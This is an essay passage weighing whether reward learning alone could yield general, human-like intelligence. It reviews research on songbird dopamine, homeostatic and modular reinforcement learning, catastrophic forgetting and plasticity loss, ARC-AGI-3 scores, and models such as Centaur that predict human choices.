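Human examples and reward play similar roles in training robots. Physical Intelligence, an American company, reported in November 2025 that it had trained a robot model called π\*0.6 on demonstrations, then on corrections from human operators and on the robot's own attempts. Learning from experience more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso. That is a large practical gain from reward, but the robot had first learned from demonstrations rather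 than by trying random movements.

### Why reward alone remains untested

By late 2026, networks that combine pretraining with reward had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same networks could discuss a novel or advise on a quarrel. Arguments that one general network could never hold so many abilities now look weak. R1-Zero's improvement and the new procedures that Abdulsalam and colleagues found also count against the strongest version of the prediction view, which holds that reward only slightly refines what a network has already learned.

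The evidence fits "prediction plus reward" best. Learning to predict human text gives the network language, a great deal of knowledge and a rough model of how people do things. Reward training then makes the useful behaviours reliable and sometimes combines them into something new. Solving an open problem shows that a network can go beyond what any person has written, but not that it could have done so without first learning from human text.

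The closest thing to a test of reward alone is the reward training of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2, which gained 0.4 points from training that greatly improved a later checkpoint. A network with random weights would presumably do no better. But this is hardly a fair test of the hypothesis, since the training lasted 500 steps and consisted entirely of written arithmetic problems. Children learn to talk before they learn arithmetic, and a defender of the hypothesis would start by giving the network a body, other agents to interact with and much easier tasks.

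## Experiments comparing one network with several modules

Language models show that one network can have many abilities, but a learner built from several modules with separate learning signals might still be better. Someone can favour modules while accepting that a single network would eventually succeed, because they expect it to learn more slowly or forget more. A stronger claim for modules is that some behaviour can't come from a single reward.

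### A bird that has to practise

A young zebra finch sings alone for weeks, listening to itself and gradually bringing its song closer to one it remembers from an adult tutor. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asked what reward would produce this. He assumed the bird's brain already contains a circuit that scores each song. The bird also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food.

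Suppose the score runs from 0 to 10 and a spell of foraging earns a reward of 5. If the score is the reward for practising, a novice scoring 2 will forage and an expert scoring 9 will practise, which is the wrong way round. If the reward is 10 minus the score, the novice practises and the expert forages, but each practice session now teaches the bird to sing worse. Byrnes's solution is to have two learners. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets more reward for better songs, and the part that plans the day gets more reward for practising when the songs are bad.

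The best reply is that both single rewards were badly chosen. Suppose the bird earns the difference between each song's score and the average score of its last hundred songs. Better songs still earn more, so it learns to sing well. A novice that is improving might earn half a point per song, while an expert earns nothing on average. If foraging earns a fifth of a point, the novice practises and the expert forages. The bird gains nothing by singing badly on purpose to lower the average, because if it drops a point now, it regains it only a hundredth at a time over the next hundred songs. However, this reward needs a record of past scores, and a novice that stops improving for a while will give up practising just when it should persist.

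Alternatively, the reward could simply be success in courtship, which practice would make more likely later. A context-sensitive network trained over many simulated lives could learn to practise while its songs are poor, much as AdA learned to experiment early in a game. But a real bird has one life and would have to learn that practice helps before it had ever courted, so either evolution supplies that knowledge or something rewards the practice itself.

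A fair test would simulate birds with a single network and birds with several modules, giving both designs the same number of weights and tuning each separately. The single network would get the improvement reward in some runs and only the courtship reward in others. If the single-network bird sang as well as the modular bird and divided its time as sensibly, separate signals would not be necessary. They might still be useful if the single network needed far more simulated lives to perform as well.

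Byrnes makes this milder claim himself in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an essay to which he later added a warning about "important errors". He imagines a pilot and a gunner who receive one joint score. Sometimes the gunner shoots badly but scores well because the pilot flew well, so the gunner learns the wrong lesson. Byrnes thinks this noise would probably average out, but that it would slow learning, and animals need to learn quickly.

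### What the bird's brain does

Real birds seem to send song feedback to a separate brain region. Dopamine is a brain chemical whose brief rises and dips often track whether things went better or worse than expected. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured it in male zebra finches while playing a short burst of sound over one syllable of the song, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. In Area X, a region specialised for singing, dopamine dipped after distorted syllables and rose when the syllable was undistorted. This happened in all 19 brain hemispheres they recorded. In a nearby region outside the song system, they found it in only 2 of 9. Both regions responded to a light that meant water was available.

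The dopamine signals also depended on whether a female was present. When one was, the males were less interested in water, and their dopamine responses to the water light shrank. The song-error signal in Area X fell by about half. Calls that the female made during the song produced a burst of dopamine there, though recordings of female calls didn't. The same pathway therefore signalled different rewards at different times.

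This supports Byrnes's claim about routing, but sending signals to separate circuits doesn't quite prove that the rewards are separate. A brain with one overall goal might still send the signal about a bad song only to the circuits that produced it, since changing the circuits for drinking wouldn't help. The evidence is weaker for the other half of his design, the reward for practising when the songs are bad. Adult finches keep singing alone after their songs are finished. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, found that finches became more motivated to sing after a period in which they couldn't, which looks more like thirst than dissatisfaction with their performance. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* describes a burst of dopamine at the start of the song in birds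 about 89 days old, whose songs were nearly fixed, but not in birds about 70 days old. A reward for practising bad songs would produce roughly the opposite pattern, although the recordings come from the song circuit and not from whatever decides when to sing.

Byrnes's second example seems harder to answer. A camper wakes to a scuttling sound, sees a huge spider running towards him, and is terrified. If his whole brain then changed to make the terror less likely next time, one effective change would be to stop recognising spiders. Perception therefore needs a learning signal that favours accuracy, even when what is perceived is unpleasant. A reward that counted bites would still teach the camper to recognise spiders, since a bite is worse than a fright, but this works when the penalty comes from the world. Much human reward and punishment, such as fear, pride and embarrassment, depends on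 how a person interprets events, and there training on reward alone would encourage wishful thinking. Training perception by prediction removes that incentive, and DreamerV3 already trains perception this way.

### Several needs in one reward

Animals have many needs, so they are a natural place to compare the two designs. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, combines the needs into one number. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory and the agents that use it. Each internal quantity, such as water or body temperature, has a set point. The *drive* measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

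d = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal is two units short of water but has no other needs. Its drive is √16 = 4. Drinking one unit reduces this to √1 = 1, for a reward of 3. If the animal is also two units short of food, the same drink reduces the drive from √32 to √17, for a reward of about 1.5. Drinking past the set point gives a negative reward. So the value of water rises with thirst and falls with hunger, and Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show this kind of competition between needs.

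Maximising the discounted total of these rewards is mathematically equivalent to minimising the discounted total of future drive, so an agent can learn to act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell regularly came before a drop in temperature, and the agent learned to shiver at the bell. An agent may also allow a larger deviation for a while if that leads to smaller ones later, as happens in a fever.

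Yoshida and his collaborators have trained agents of this kind with camera images and continuous control of a simulated body. The agents learned to move around as a by-product of keeping themselves fed. The researchers have also tried the approach on a real robot. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that the body stays the same while the agent does nothing. Its agent learned from a single combined drive to maintain its levels of two resources while coping with tired muscles and a need for sleep. The ForageWorld agent likewise managed its several needs with one reward.

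A learner with many needs therefore doesn't require many modules. But these experiments mostly show that a single network works, and they don't include a modular agent, which might have worked better.

### One network against one per need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares one network with several modules. The agent can move in four directions on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It observes the nine squares around it and its own level of each resource. Each level drops by 0.004 per step and rises by the amount of that resource on the agent's new square. All four levels start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. The agent has one life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its reserves are running down.

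The single agent is a *deep Q-network*, which estimates the future reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its reward is the reduction in the combined drive. The modular agent has four such networks, which all receive the same observations, but each learns from a reward for one need. The agent adds the four estimates for each action and takes the action with the largest total.

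Both agents at first act partly at random to explore. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal also provides exploration for the others. When thirst is the most pressing need, the agent heads for water, and the network responsible for food gets experience of places it would never have led the agent to.

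The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner than the single network, which first overshot its set points. From halfway through each agent's life, Dulberg and colleagues held the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network let them drift, with no clear recovery.

The comparison was fair in some respects. Each design had about 1.09 million weights, and Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings on the single network and reused them for the modular one, which if anything favours the single network. But they didn't try a larger single network, or one with memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra capacity would have closed the gap between the two designs, though more exploration closed at least part of it.

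The two designs also had different rewards, which probably matters a good deal for the last result. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues chose, the combined drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, and each module's drive is the square of its own deviation. If one level is 1 below its set point and the rest are perfect, correcting it gives a reward of 1 in either design. But if the fourth level is held at 20, which is 15 too high, correcting the same shortage reduces the combined drive only from √(15⁴ + 1), or about 225.002, to √15⁴, or 225. The single network then receives a reward of about 0.002, while the responsible module in the other agent still receives 1.

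So the single network may have neglected its other needs mainly because its reward for meeting them had almost vanished. The same competition between needs makes the formula lifelike, since people do neglect less urgent needs in an emergency, but it is a poor rule when the problem is permanent and can't be fixed. Repeating the test with a single network that receives the plain sum of the four separate rewards would show how much the division into modules contributed. This objection applies less obviously to the exploration result.

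The published version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers a wider range of environments. The modular agents adapted better when the environment changed, and they kept their advantage as the number of needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this advantage to the built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations. They add that the advantage may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

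Dividing a network can help even when there is only one goal. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares agents that have to steer to a target they can't always see. Agents with specialised parts learned to estimate their position and control their movements better than less specialised agents, and coped better with changed versions of the task. Their paths also resembled those of well-trained monkeys. However, the designers knew which parts the task called for, and a general learner isn't given that information.

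Modules also have a drawback, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars pointed out in 2003. Each module may estimate the value of an action as if that module will choose every later action. Suppose an agent can step left for food worth 1, step right for water worth 1, or wait. Either step ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The food module's estimate for waiting is 0.9, calculated as if the agent will step left next, and the water module's is also 0.9, calculated as if the agent will step right. The total for waiting is 1.8, against 1 for either step, so the agent waits for ever. Modules can avoid this by learning from what the agent as a whole actually does next, but this makes them less independent.

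### Specialised parts inside one network

A single network can also develop specialised groups of units during training, without anyone designing them. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two signals is stronger. An extra input indicated which task to do. After training, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied in each task and found that the units fell into clusters. When they silenced one cluster, the network got worse at the tasks that relied on it but stayed good at others.

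In a 2024 paper, Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo looked more closely at how such networks compute. They describe "dynamical motifs", patterns of activity that perform one step of a task and appear in every task that needs that step. For example, tasks that involve remembering a direction share a ring of stable states, where each point represents one direction. A trained network could learn a new task quickly by recombining motifs it already had. The motifs corresponded to separate clusters of units when the units' activity could only be positive, like a neuron's firing rate.

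These networks learned from correct answers rather than reward, but there is no obvious reason why reward training would prevent clusters from forming. The findings weaken the common argument that selective brain damage reveals innate modules. If a stroke takes away a patient's speech but not her arithmetic, this shows that the adult brain uses different parts for the two, but not that she was born with a module for speech. Stronger evidence for an innate module is that language usually ends up in much the same places in different people, since a network that starts with random weights could put a cluster anywhere. Even this isn't decisive, because reading also has a fairly consistent location in the brain, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have reserved a place for it.

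Clusters of this kind aren't modules in Byrnes's sense, because one learning signal trains them all. A single network can develop one part for singing and another for planning the day, but that doesn't solve the problem of what reward to give the bird.

### Learning one task after another

The most serious difficulty for a single network is that its tasks share weights. A tiny network with weights w and v can illustrate this. Its output is w + vc, where c is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. Task A requires an output of 1 and task B an output of −1, so w = 1 and v = −2 would solve both. If both weights start at zero, training on A raises w to 1 and leaves v at 0. Training on B then has to lower w + v from 1 to −1. Standard training changes both weights equally, so it ends with w = 0 and v = −1. The network now does task B perfectly, but its output in task A has fallen from 1 to 0.

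This is *catastrophic forgetting*, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 after teaching a network one set of addition facts and then another. The tiny network forgot even though it had enough capacity for both tasks and its input identified the task. If the two tasks had alternated throughout training, it would have learned to do both. Most of the general networks described so far have avoided the problem by training on a mixture of their tasks. People's experience doesn't come in such a mixture, yet they can still ride a bicycle after a year of doing other things.

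In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks by penalizing changes to the weights that had mattered most to them. In the example, the penalty would keep w near 1, and the network would learn the new task by changing v. With this penalty, one network learned a series of Atari games without forgetting the earlier ones, but it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, but the networks can't learn from each other, and the designer has to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

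Networks that keep training may also lose their *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The networks reached about 89% accuracy on early tasks but only about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the same as a network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, but the networks had lost plasticity, as many units had stopped responding to anything and some weights had grown very large. A simulated four-legged robot trained with reward had the same problem. It learned to walk, but as the friction of the ground kept changing, it got worse at adjusting and eventually walked badly.

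Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called *continual backpropagation*. It tracks each unit's usefulness, measured roughly as its recent activity multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Every so often it replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it can't be replaced until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks, and with a small penalty on large weights the robot kept walking too.

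This remedy for lost plasticity could make forgetting worse. If a network spends a month cooking, a unit it uses only for chess will appear useless, and the method may replace it. A single network that learns continually has to keep the units it will need again while freeing others for new learning, even though it is unknown which ones later tasks will require.

Later work suggests that the loss of plasticity, at least, is not a fundamental limit. Clare Lyle and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2024 that it has several independent causes, and that combining two ordinary techniques largely prevents it: keeping each layer's activity within a standard range and steadily shrinking the weights. Forgetting has been harder to prevent. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also in 2024, addressed both problems with one rule, which makes small changes to the useful parts of a network and larger, partly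 random changes to the rest. In long reinforcement learning runs, a standard method made early progress and then declined, while theirs avoided the decline. Sutton and Javed's NetworkIDBD has a similar aim. All of these methods keep a single network and give its parts different rates of learning, which provides some of the benefit of modules without anyone having to decide where one module ends and another begins.

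## Comparisons with people doing the same tasks

One way to test whether models behave like people is to give both the same task. Some studies compare how well they perform, while others compare how they go about it, such as which option they choose next and which mistakes they repeat. By late 2026, AI systems were close to people at learning small new games, but it is much less clear whether any of them learns the way people do.

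### Learning a new game

In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded people learning several Atari games. The players became competent within minutes, whereas the best reinforcement learning agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. But unlike the agents, which started with random weights, the players already had a lifetime of experience with ladders, keys and being chased.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior experience helps people play a video game. They changed how a simple platform game looked without changing its rules, for example by disguising the objects or making similar things look different. People finished the original game in about two minutes, but some of the altered versions took them over 20. Most of the changes made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent, because it had started without the expectations that people bring to a game.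 The most useful expectations were very general ones, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

This makes the comparison somewhat less unfavourable to the agents, since people also learn slowly when their prior knowledge doesn't apply. Even so, 20 minutes is far less than hundreds of hours. The experiment also doesn't show whether adults were born with these expectations or learned them as toddlers.

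In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues built many of these expectations into a program, including that a game contains objects and agents with goals. The program worked out the rules from what happened and used them to explore and plan. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as efficiently as people did, and far faster than standard deep networks. This is good evidence that the right assumptions are enough for learning at human speed, but weaker evidence on whether a general network could acquire those assumptions through reward.

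The current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every game at launch, while frontier models scored under 1%.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a capable first-time human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

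(h / a)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A score under 1% can therefore mean that a model solved levels using far more actions than the person, or that it didn't solve them. Only actions in the game count, so the score is a fairly good measure of how much a player learns from each action, but it doesn't reflect how much computation the player uses between actions.

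By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", from the same month, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If Fable had finished every level and been equally inefficient on each, that score would mean it used about an eighth more actions than the human baseline. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results suggests that some of its shortfall came from the software around the model rather than an inability to learn the games.

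Neural networks can now learn an unfamiliar game from a small amount of play. But the networks that did this had first learned from human text, which gave them something like the advantage that Dubey's players had, so their success doesn't show what reward alone could do. It also shows competence rather than human-like behaviour, because two players can finish a level in the same number of moves after making quite different mistakes.

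### A good score and a good partner

Even among agents whose whole job is to work with people, the more competent one is not necessarily the more human-like. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets people play online in the same simulated worlds researchers use to train agents. One team used the software with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, to compare two agents trained without any human data.

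The first agent, E3T, learned by playing with a noisy version of itself and trying to predict that partner's actions. The second, CEC, also played only with itself, but in millions of different generated kitchens. E3T completed more episodes with human partners, but people preferred CEC and rated it as more adaptive and more human-like. Recordings of the games showed that CEC collided with people less than E3T did.

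This is encouraging for the hypothesis, since CEC seems to have learned some consideration for its partner from training in a wide range of environments, without any examples of human play. It is also a reason for caution about using task scores to measure human-likeness, because the agent that people found less human-like scored higher.

### Choosing between drifting rewards

Studies of process often use much simpler tasks, because it is easier to work out what people are doing when they have only a few options. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amount drifted over time, so players had to keep checking whether another option had become better. Each game lasted 150 choices, and most people played five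 games, for a total of about 618,000 choices.

Psychologists usually model such learning by giving each option a value Q and updating it after each reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves toward the reward. If an option has a value of 50, gives a reward of 80, and α is 0.5, its new value is 65. The difference between the reward and the current value, r − Q, is the *reward prediction error*. The model usually chooses the option with the highest value, with some randomness. In the best classic version that Eckstein and colleagues found, the values of unchosen options also fade back to a starting level, and the model tends to repeat or avoid its last choice. This version has six adjustable numbers.

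They then replaced parts of this model with neural networks, step by step, and gave the networks access to more information. They fitted each model to the choices of 690 people and tested it on 86 others:

| Model | Information it can use | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | Each option's running value, the latest reward and the last choice | 60.6% |
| Flexible version | The same, with networks in place of the equations | 60.8% |
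| Version with context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Version with memory | A separate memory of past rewards and another of past choices | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. The flexible version could have learned any formula for updating a running value, but it learned nearly the same rule as the classic equation and did not perform statistically significantly better. The classic model falls short because people were using information about the past that a running value does not keep, not because its formula was badly chosen.

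The version with memory converts each reward directly into a new value for the option it has just chosen, instead of keeping a running value. Its memory of earlier rewards determines how strongly it responds, so a payment of 60 points can count for more or less depending on what came before. Some parts of the memory track the last few rewards, while others track how high rewards have been over the whole game. One part also predicted people's response times, which Eckstein and colleagues hadn't used in fitting it.

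The models also differ in their mistakes. Suppose one option has just paid 40 and then 60, and another has paid 80 and then 60. Starting from a value of 50 with α at 0.5, the classic model values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so it is more likely to stay with the option whose payments fell. People were more likely to stay with an option whose payments had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. People also chose the same option for an average of 6.9 trials in a row. The flexible version of the classic model averaged 4.5 when it played by itself, and the version with memory averaged 7.5.

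The preference for rising rewards matters for the hypothesis because it is a mistake in this game. The payments drift almost at random, so a rise doesn't predict another rise. Each payment is also noisy, so a learner that knew exactly how the payments drifted would average the recent ones. If it kept choosing the same option, it would give the latest payment about half the weight, as the classic model does when α is about 0.5. A network trained by reward on this game alone would therefore probably not acquire the human preference, but it might if it had trained in a wider world where trends tend to last.

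Eckstein and colleagues trained the networks in the table to predict people's choices, not to win points, so none of them learned from reward in that sense. The 68.3% is an estimate of how predictable people are in this game, given this much data. The study did not test whether a general network trained on reward would behave like a person.

The result does count against the theory that people learn by adjusting one stored value per option, which is what many psychologists mean by "reinforcement learning". The hypothesis doesn't depend on that theory, though the two are easy to confuse. A context-sensitive network can adapt to a new game through its memory, which need not consist of four running averages. The finding that people use a richer memory is therefore compatible with such a network, but equally compatible with several specialised systems.

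The version with memory processes rewards and past choices in separate parts and adds their outputs only at the end. It predicted people's behaviour as well as the unrestricted network did. This suggests that the separation reasonably describes how people play, though both parts learned from a single training signal, so they aren't modules in the strict sense.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted each model to all participants at once. A network with a good memory can therefore partly identify what sort of player it is predicting, which improves its predictions without showing how any one person learns. Their further analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the main result, but they couldn't rule out that it contributed.

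Their interpretation has also shifted. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, an earlier analysis of a public dataset, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) called the way people learn from reward "strikingly similar to classic RL", though they already found signs of additional memory. That dataset had only three payment schedules. The later study gave each player different ones, which made it easier to see what the classic model was missing.

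### Working memory and habit

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) finds no sign of ordinary value learning in a task that psychologists had long explained partly by such learning. She analysed seven datasets with 594 people in total, including children and people with schizophrenia.

In the main version of the task, a person sees one picture at a time and presses one of three keys. Each picture has one correct key, and the feedback is always truthful. A block contains two to six pictures, and each comes up 10 to 15 times. People answer almost perfectly after a few tries when there are two pictures, but improve gradually when there are six. This suggests that with six pictures they can no longer hold all the answers in working memory and are relying on a slower kind of learning.

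Researchers usually assumed that the slower process learns values. Collins tested this by looking at people's errors. Each picture has two wrong keys, and people who learn from failure should avoid the one they have tried more often. They did so when a block had few pictures, but with six pictures, their choice of error appeared unaffected by earlier failures in four of the five datasets with blocks that large. In two datasets, people who made an error late in learning were more likely to choose the wrong key they had pressed more often. Random lapses can't explain this, because enough of them to produce the pattern would have made people learn much worse than they did.

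Collins explains the pattern with two processes. Working memory stores the result of a correct press at once but fades over the following trials. The second process is a habit that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether or not it was correct. Suppose each link starts at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a wrong press, a value learner would lower the link to 0.30:

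1/3 + 0.1 × (0 − 1/3) = 0.30

The habit would raise it to 0.40, just as it would after a correct press:

1/3 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.40

In the best-fitting model, an error can move the habit by a smaller step than a success does, but always in the same direction.

The probability of pressing each key is a weighted average of the probabilities given by two processes, working memory and habit. The weight on working memory is ρ × min(1, K/n), where n is the number of pictures, K is the number a person can hold in mind, and ρ is how much that person relies on memory overall. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, the weight is 0.9 with three pictures and 0.45 with six. With six pictures, habit therefore has the larger weight, 0.55, and some habits repeat old mistakes.

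In Collins's simulations of a two-armed bandit, a habit unaffected by results performed at chance on its own. But when working memory had as little as half the influence over choices, it steered enough of them to the better lever for the habit to strengthen that one. The habit then looked very much like a value learner, which may be why researchers had mistaken one for the other.

The same model fitted best in a version of the task with unreliable feedback, where averaging rewards over many trials would have been useful. Even so, the evidence against value learning is not conclusive. A model with all three processes fitted less well once Collins penalised it for its extra complexity, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. She also accepts that value learning might show up in other tasks, or take a form she didn't test.

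Collins and Eckstein used different tasks and methods, but both found that people combine a fairly rich memory with a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. This fits poorly with a literal reading of the claim about humans, in which reward directly strengthens or weakens each action. It fits better if reward, over a much longer period, shaped a network that then uses memory and habit.

To behave like people, a general network would have to reproduce their failures as well as their successes. A player with perfect memory makes at most two errors per picture, and one on average. A network with AdA's four-minute memory, or a language model's much longer one, would probably do better than people at this task. With a smaller memory, it would learn more slowly as more pictures were added. It is harder to say whether it would also repeat its old errors.

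A network that is rewarded for accuracy and short of memory could learn to keep its past actions and discard some of the outcomes. Suppose a player is right 80% of the time by late in a block. If she remembers only which key she last pressed for a picture, and not whether it was correct, she can press it again and still be right 80% of the time. Forgetting the result saves memory with only a modest loss of accuracy. Collins makes a related suggestion, that repeating past actions may be an efficient way to get most of the benefit of value learning.

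### Predicting people in 160 experiments

Each of these models describes one small task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many tasks with one network, called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments, including bandits, memory tests and gambles, as text to make Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had seen and done so far. They left the original weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

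For people who weren't in its training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made (a geometric average, calculated from the model's reported error of 0.44). The figure was about 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. It also predicted choices better than Llama in an experiment with a new cover story, in a bandit task with three levers, and on a set of logic problems, even though its training data, Psych-101, contained no logical reasoning.

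Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts people's choices well but doubt that it behaves or thinks like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a poor model can predict well if it is given a person's real choices up to that moment. In a bandit task whose good and bad levers swap halfway through, people mostly repeat their last choice. A model that always predicts repetition will be right on most trials and wrong when the person changes levers. If the model plays the task by itself, it will never change levers.

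When Centaur played by itself, with its own choices added to the history, it adapted weakly in the bandit with a swap, and in some runs not at all. The untuned Llama model was worse at predicting choices but adapted more naturally. In another bandit, people explore more with six choices left than with one, but Centaur did not. It also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that it hadn't trained on.

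Binz and colleagues had run Centaur by itself on the same exploration task and reported a good match with people. They compared average rewards (54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people) and an overall measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of choices remaining. Both results can be right, since two players can earn the same average reward with different strategies. Namazova and colleagues' comparison is the better test of how Centaur makes its choices, because the experiment was designed to show how choices change as fewer remain.

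Centaur also lacks some human limits. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no comparable limit and that its memory doesn't fade. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike people's. According to O'Grady (2025), critics complained that it could recall far too many digits. Human memory limits produce the errors in Collins's task.

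Centaur might also be ignoring the experiments and just continuing the pattern of key presses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the earlier key presses, it beat them on two.

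In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this more widely. They trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet also hid what people had seen and the feedback they received, the models fell below chance. So models of this kind make little use of instructions, as Liu and Ding found, but generally do use what happens in the experiment.

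Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new people's behaviour in familiar experiments. Larger models were clearly better in 18 new experiments, so extra capacity evidently helps mainly with new tasks.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. This seems right. Centaur is good evidence that one network can represent a wide range of human choices, but it learned them by imitating 60,000 people in psychology experiments, a bit like the network that copies one woman's every move.

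How reward affects a language model's resemblance to people is a separate question. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses a larger version of the same dataset to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made models of every family and size worse at matching human choices, and the decline was greater in newer models. Earlier models showed some human biases, while later ones made more rational choices instead.

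Post-training usually mixes imitation with rewards for correct and helpful answers, so reward in general may not be the cause. But the finding counts against the expectation that more reward training makes a network more human-like by default. If people's biases come from a reward, that reward must be rather different from those used in post-training, or must act on a learner with tighter limits.

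### Networks trained on reward, then compared with people

The research programme closest to the hypothesis is "meta-learned models of cognition", which Marcel Binz and colleagues set out in 2023. Researchers train a network with memory on a family of tasks like those people meet in life, much as DeepMind trained AdA, then give the network and a group of people the same new task. Any resemblance between their behaviour is more interesting than in Centaur's case, because the network did not learn its strategy by copying people.

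In 2022 Binz and Eric Schulz used this method to study exploration in bandit tasks. They trained networks to earn reward while limiting how many bits it took to describe each network. These networks matched human exploration better than several standard formulas did. Tightening the limit made them behave more like patients with brain damage, and loosening it reproduced changes seen during adolescence. This supports the idea that human quirks could come from reward combined with limited resources, though Binz and Schulz chose the limit and the tasks.

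Oh and Gobet describe another example, this time in planning. Kristopher Jensen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a maze, where it could either move or spend time imagining a sequence of moves. The designers gave it the ability to imagine moves, but it learned when to use that ability. It thought more in unfamiliar situations, where thinking was worth the delay, and this helped to explain why people pause for longer at some points than at others.

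The *NiceWebRL* paper describes a maze experiment in which people planned less than one might expect. People and agents first learned routes that passed an object, which later became the goal. People could reach it, but they often reused a familiar route when a shorter one existed, and they responded quickly enough to suggest that they had stored a solution. An older type of agent couldn't reach the new goal at all. Carvalho and colleagues developed a new agent that, during practice, also imagined pursuing nearby objects it had passed. It reused old routes much as people did, and the result held in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent learned from reward, but its designers had built in the imagined practice, which a general network would have to discover.

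Reward-trained networks have also behaved differently from people on the same task. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues gave people and agents grids of hidden tiles, with a reward for uncovering tiles of one colour and a penalty for the other. Some of the patterns were generated by simple abstract rules, while others had closely matching local statistics but no such rules. People did better on the patterns with rules, but the agents typically did better on those without, even after training by reward on many grids of the same kind.

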